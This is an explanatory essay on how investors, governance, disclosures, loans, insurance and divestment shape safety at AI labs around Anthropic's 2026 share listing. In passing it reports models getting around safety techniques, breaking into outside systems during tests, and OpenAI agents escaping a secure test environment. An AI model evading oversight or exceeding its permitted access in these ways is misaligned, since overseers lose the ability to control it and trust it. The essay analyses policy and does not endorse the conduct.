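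Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters, because a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of those votes, according to Anthropic's listing documents. Its strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes and influence it through contracts instead. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to release a model early if it is about to miss a target.

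The founders don't have complete control either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders could dissolve the trust, but only if all seven founders agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might use this power to win a dispute over delaying a risky model.

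Employees may care more about the share price than most investors do. NPR estimates that employees hold $232 billion of shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. A safety delay that cut the share price by 10 percent could therefore cost a typical early employee millions of dollars.

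The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit faced this kind of pressure in November 2023, after they dismissed Sam Altman. They had the legal authority to dismiss him and no duty to maximise profits. But investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour rather than carelessness about safety, so the episode is better evidence of who holds power in a lab than of how investors view safety.

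Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection against pressure to put shareholders' returns first. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Any such discount did not stop buyers from paying more than the proposed price range.

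### What Anthropic has to tell investors

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish results every quarter, so investors can see fairly quickly whether a delayed model has hurt sales. It also has to warn them about serious risks. Its first public filing contained 69,800 words on such risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Some of the warnings concern safety directly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

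Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warnings are very unusual for a share sale, but milder than Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan reports as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

Disclosing a risk doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. A detailed warning mainly makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The second prospectus would be most useful to officials, since it would describe harm to people who have no shares to sell.

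### The case that investors restrain labs

A lab that caused a scandal could lose customers, face lawsuits and pay more for its next loan. In November, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. Investors who foresee these consequences have a reason to want careful testing.

A reputation for safety may also attract money. Critics who accuse Anthropic of using its safety image to court investors assume that it does. But investors who can't check how careful a lab is may reward the appearance of care almost as much as actual care.

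Investors tolerated both caution and carelessness from Anthropic in 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won most of its case against the government in a district court in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or stay away because of the dispute. Its models had also broken into outside systems during tests that summer, but the company still held the largest share sale on record.

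Investors put the least financial pressure on labs over the worst outcomes. Suppose an investor believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Selling Anthropic's shares and buying government bonds would not protect the investor, because the bonds would also be worthless if everyone died. Even investors who take the risk seriously therefore have little financial reason to prefer other assets. Share prices may barely reflect the chance of extinction, although investors can punish a lab for a lawsuit or a data leak.

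### The case that investors make labs race

Some heads of labs agree that competition is dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman told a conference in November that the labs were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which he called a bad thing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that if companies are racing for market share and investors' cash, they shouldn't be the ones to police the race. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing down.

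A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford a pause of a few months. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third. If revenue would have grown as fast in the next quarter, but delaying a model for three months kept it flat, Anthropic would lose about $7.7 billion in sales. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing.

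Anthropic would find a pause of several years much harder to fund than a shorter one, because its compute bills will rise even if its sales don't. OpenAI is less able to fund a pause, because its customers cover less than half of its costs. It would have to persuade investors to pay for one while rivals released better models.

Labs also have reasons to race that don't come from investors. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, and they started the company to build AI more carefully than OpenAI did. Google DeepMind competes at the frontier without having to raise outside money. If labs depended less on investors, that would remove one source of pressure, but they would still want to stay ahead of one another and of China.

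### Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it builds more dangerous models. The new version dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

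That reason concerns rivals rather than investors. Anthropic was also not desperate for cash, having raised $30 billion that month. But the two pressures are hard to separate, because a lab that falls behind its rivals also becomes less attractive to investors. The decision fits the racing argument better than the restraint argument, though it doesn't show that any investor asked for the change.

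Anthropic's later statements differ on whether it would slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its listing documents as ruling this out. By his account, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But on the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounded like a unilateral promise, saying that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said.

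Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) clarified his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. He also called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

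In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, Anthropic probably couldn't finance the slowdown alone, even if its founders wanted one. But if a few months of extra testing would be enough, money is a poor reason to skip it.

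### The statement before the listing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories, who disagree about much else, include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up.

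The center made three charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its scaling policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge is well supported if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, and the second matches what Anthropic did. Neither is enough to determine whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The statement says those rivals are racing too, but objects that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

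In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The idea is that rivals will copy a careful lab that makes money. That gives Anthropic a reason to stay commercially successful, but it also makes almost any step to keep up with rivals easy to justify on safety grounds.

The statement had no obvious effect on the sale. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, but most investors had probably placed their orders before it appeared. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. AI shares had been falling since June, so the drop doesn't show that investors shared the signatories' concerns.

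### The lawsuit over slowing down

If no lab can afford to slow down alone, they could all slow down together, but that may be illegal. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the statements amounted to an agreement among competitors that would leave customers with worse products for their money.

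They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff had asked for government help with a global slowdown, so the statement is at least as good evidence that there was no agreement to slow down yet.

The companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said OpenAI need not wait for one. Their public replies to each other may not prove a case, since US courts require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The suit could still make company lawyers wary of joint safety plans, because US antitrust law triples any damages. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would give the companies an exemption.

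Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not object to labs asking Congress for rules or an exemption, or to each lab slowing down separately. OpenAI soon slowed down on its own. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. In November, OpenAI was still seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors can evidently accept a pause that follows a specific failure, but that is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead.

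### Divestment

When an investor sells shares in an AI company on the stock market, the company loses no money, because another investor buys them. Some people concerned about AI risk argue that investors should sell, but this can hurt the company only by lowering the price at which it sells new shares. If divestment cut Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the company would have to sell about 1 percent more shares to raise $50 billion, which would cost existing owners about $500 million.

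Studies of other industries suggest that even this may be optimistic. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the finance scholars Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found that divestment changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little effect on share prices. A boycott can still spread disapproval and encourage governments to act, and in South Africa this may have mattered more than the financial effect.

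Shareholders who stay can try to change a company from within. The Nobel economist Oliver Hart, who signed the November statement, compared this approach with divestment in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), written with Eleonora Broccardo and Luigi Zingales. In their model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, whereas divestment works only if nearly everyone cares a lot. But voting has little effect at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1 percent. Delaware law also lets investors with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue to make its directors balance the interests they are supposed to serve, though judges would probably give the directors wide discretion.

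Donors who fund AI safety work face a harder choice about whether to own AI shares. In a forum debate under Todd's essay on a possible crash, one reader argued that people who own AI shares may hesitate to support a pause that would make them poorer. Todd was uneasy about this too, but pointed to what donors could lose by selling. If transformative AI arrived and AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market to 50 percent, their shares would do ten times as well as the market as a whole, and donors without them would miss most of the gains just when they needed the money. That advantage has shrunk as AI shares have risen. If AI companies now made up 25 percent of the market and grew to 50 percent, their shares would do only twice as well as the market.

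### Conditions on loans and insurance

Lenders could make safety measures a condition of their loans. Since 2003, many banks have applied a shared set of environmental and social standards, the Equator Principles, when they finance large projects. Data centre lenders could similarly require any lab using the building to let outside evaluators test its models.

The financing chain makes this difficult because the lab often isn't a party to the loan. Even a lender with a direct claim on a lab would hesitate to cut off the lab's compute for a safety violation, because the lab might then be unable to repay. The lender could charge a higher interest rate instead. On the $35 billion that Apollo and Blackstone set out to raise for Anthropic's chips, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost about $88 million a year, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

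If some lenders stopped funding AI, others would replace them, at least while AI loans paid well, much as others did when Pimco cut its holdings in October. A refusal to lend has more effect on a neocloud already struggling to raise money. Rules from bank regulators would be harder to avoid than voluntary standards, but much of the lending comes from private credit funds outside those regulators' authority.

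Compulsory liability insurance would apply to every lab in a country, so careful insurers would not lose business to investors who took less care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it to stop developers from escaping large claims through bankruptcy. If a lab had to insure against $100 billion of damage, and an insurer put the chance of that damage at 1 percent a year, the annual premium would be about $1 billion before the insurer's own costs. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the lab $500 million a year. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it would not cover a three-month delay that lost the lab $7.7 billion of sales.

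Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The US nuclear industry has a similar problem, so the law caps reactor owners' liability for an accident at about $16 billion in total. Owners must buy private insurance and share any costs above what it covers, up to the cap. A similar cap for AI would make insurance available, but it would give labs less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

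### What a crash would do to safety work

Todd expected an AI crash to reduce donations, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own AI shares, and their capital might halve. He thought the drop in funding would probably be smaller than in 2023, after the FTX collapse, and would come when AI was arriving later and safety work was a little less urgent. One reader suggested that pessimists should hold investments that rise when AI shares fall, so that they have money to make use of any extra time a crash gives them.

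Anthropic's listing has changed the scale of this problem. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. By NPR's figures, that is at least $112 billion, or about $56 billion if the share price halved. If 1 percent of the smaller sum went to AI safety, the field would still receive $560 million. It could have more money after a crash than it had a few years ago, but it would depend even more heavily on a single company's shares and on donors with a stake in that company.

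Safety staff inside companies could be more vulnerable to cuts. Microsoft dismissed its AI ethics and society team in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs, shortly after agreeing to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. A lab cutting costs after a crash might likewise dismiss safety staff to protect the research that leads to new products. That would save little, though, because labs spend far more on compute than on safety staff.

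Todd also thought that a crash would make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists and that politicians would lose their sense of urgency. Another forum writer thought that advocates could instead use a crash to push for limits on large models, approval before release and international treaties, because investors would be gone, the public angry and AI lobbyists out of favour. A third worried that the safety movement might gain time from a slowdown but have lost the credibility to use it.

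Congress passed major laws after the last two big crashes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for company accounting, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened the rules for banks. Both laws dealt with the causes of investors' losses. After an AI crash, Congress might find it easier to regulate off-balance-sheet debt than dangerous models, unless the models had helped to cause the crash.

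The cause of the crash would also affect how credible the warnings seemed. If AI shares fell because models had stopped improving, Todd's fear would probably come true. If they fell because interest rates rose, labs would keep releasing better models for a year or two on compute that others had already paid for, and it would be hard to dismiss the danger as imaginary. Advocates would then have a better chance of winning a pause, but the labs, short of money, would have more reason to resist any rule that delayed their next product.
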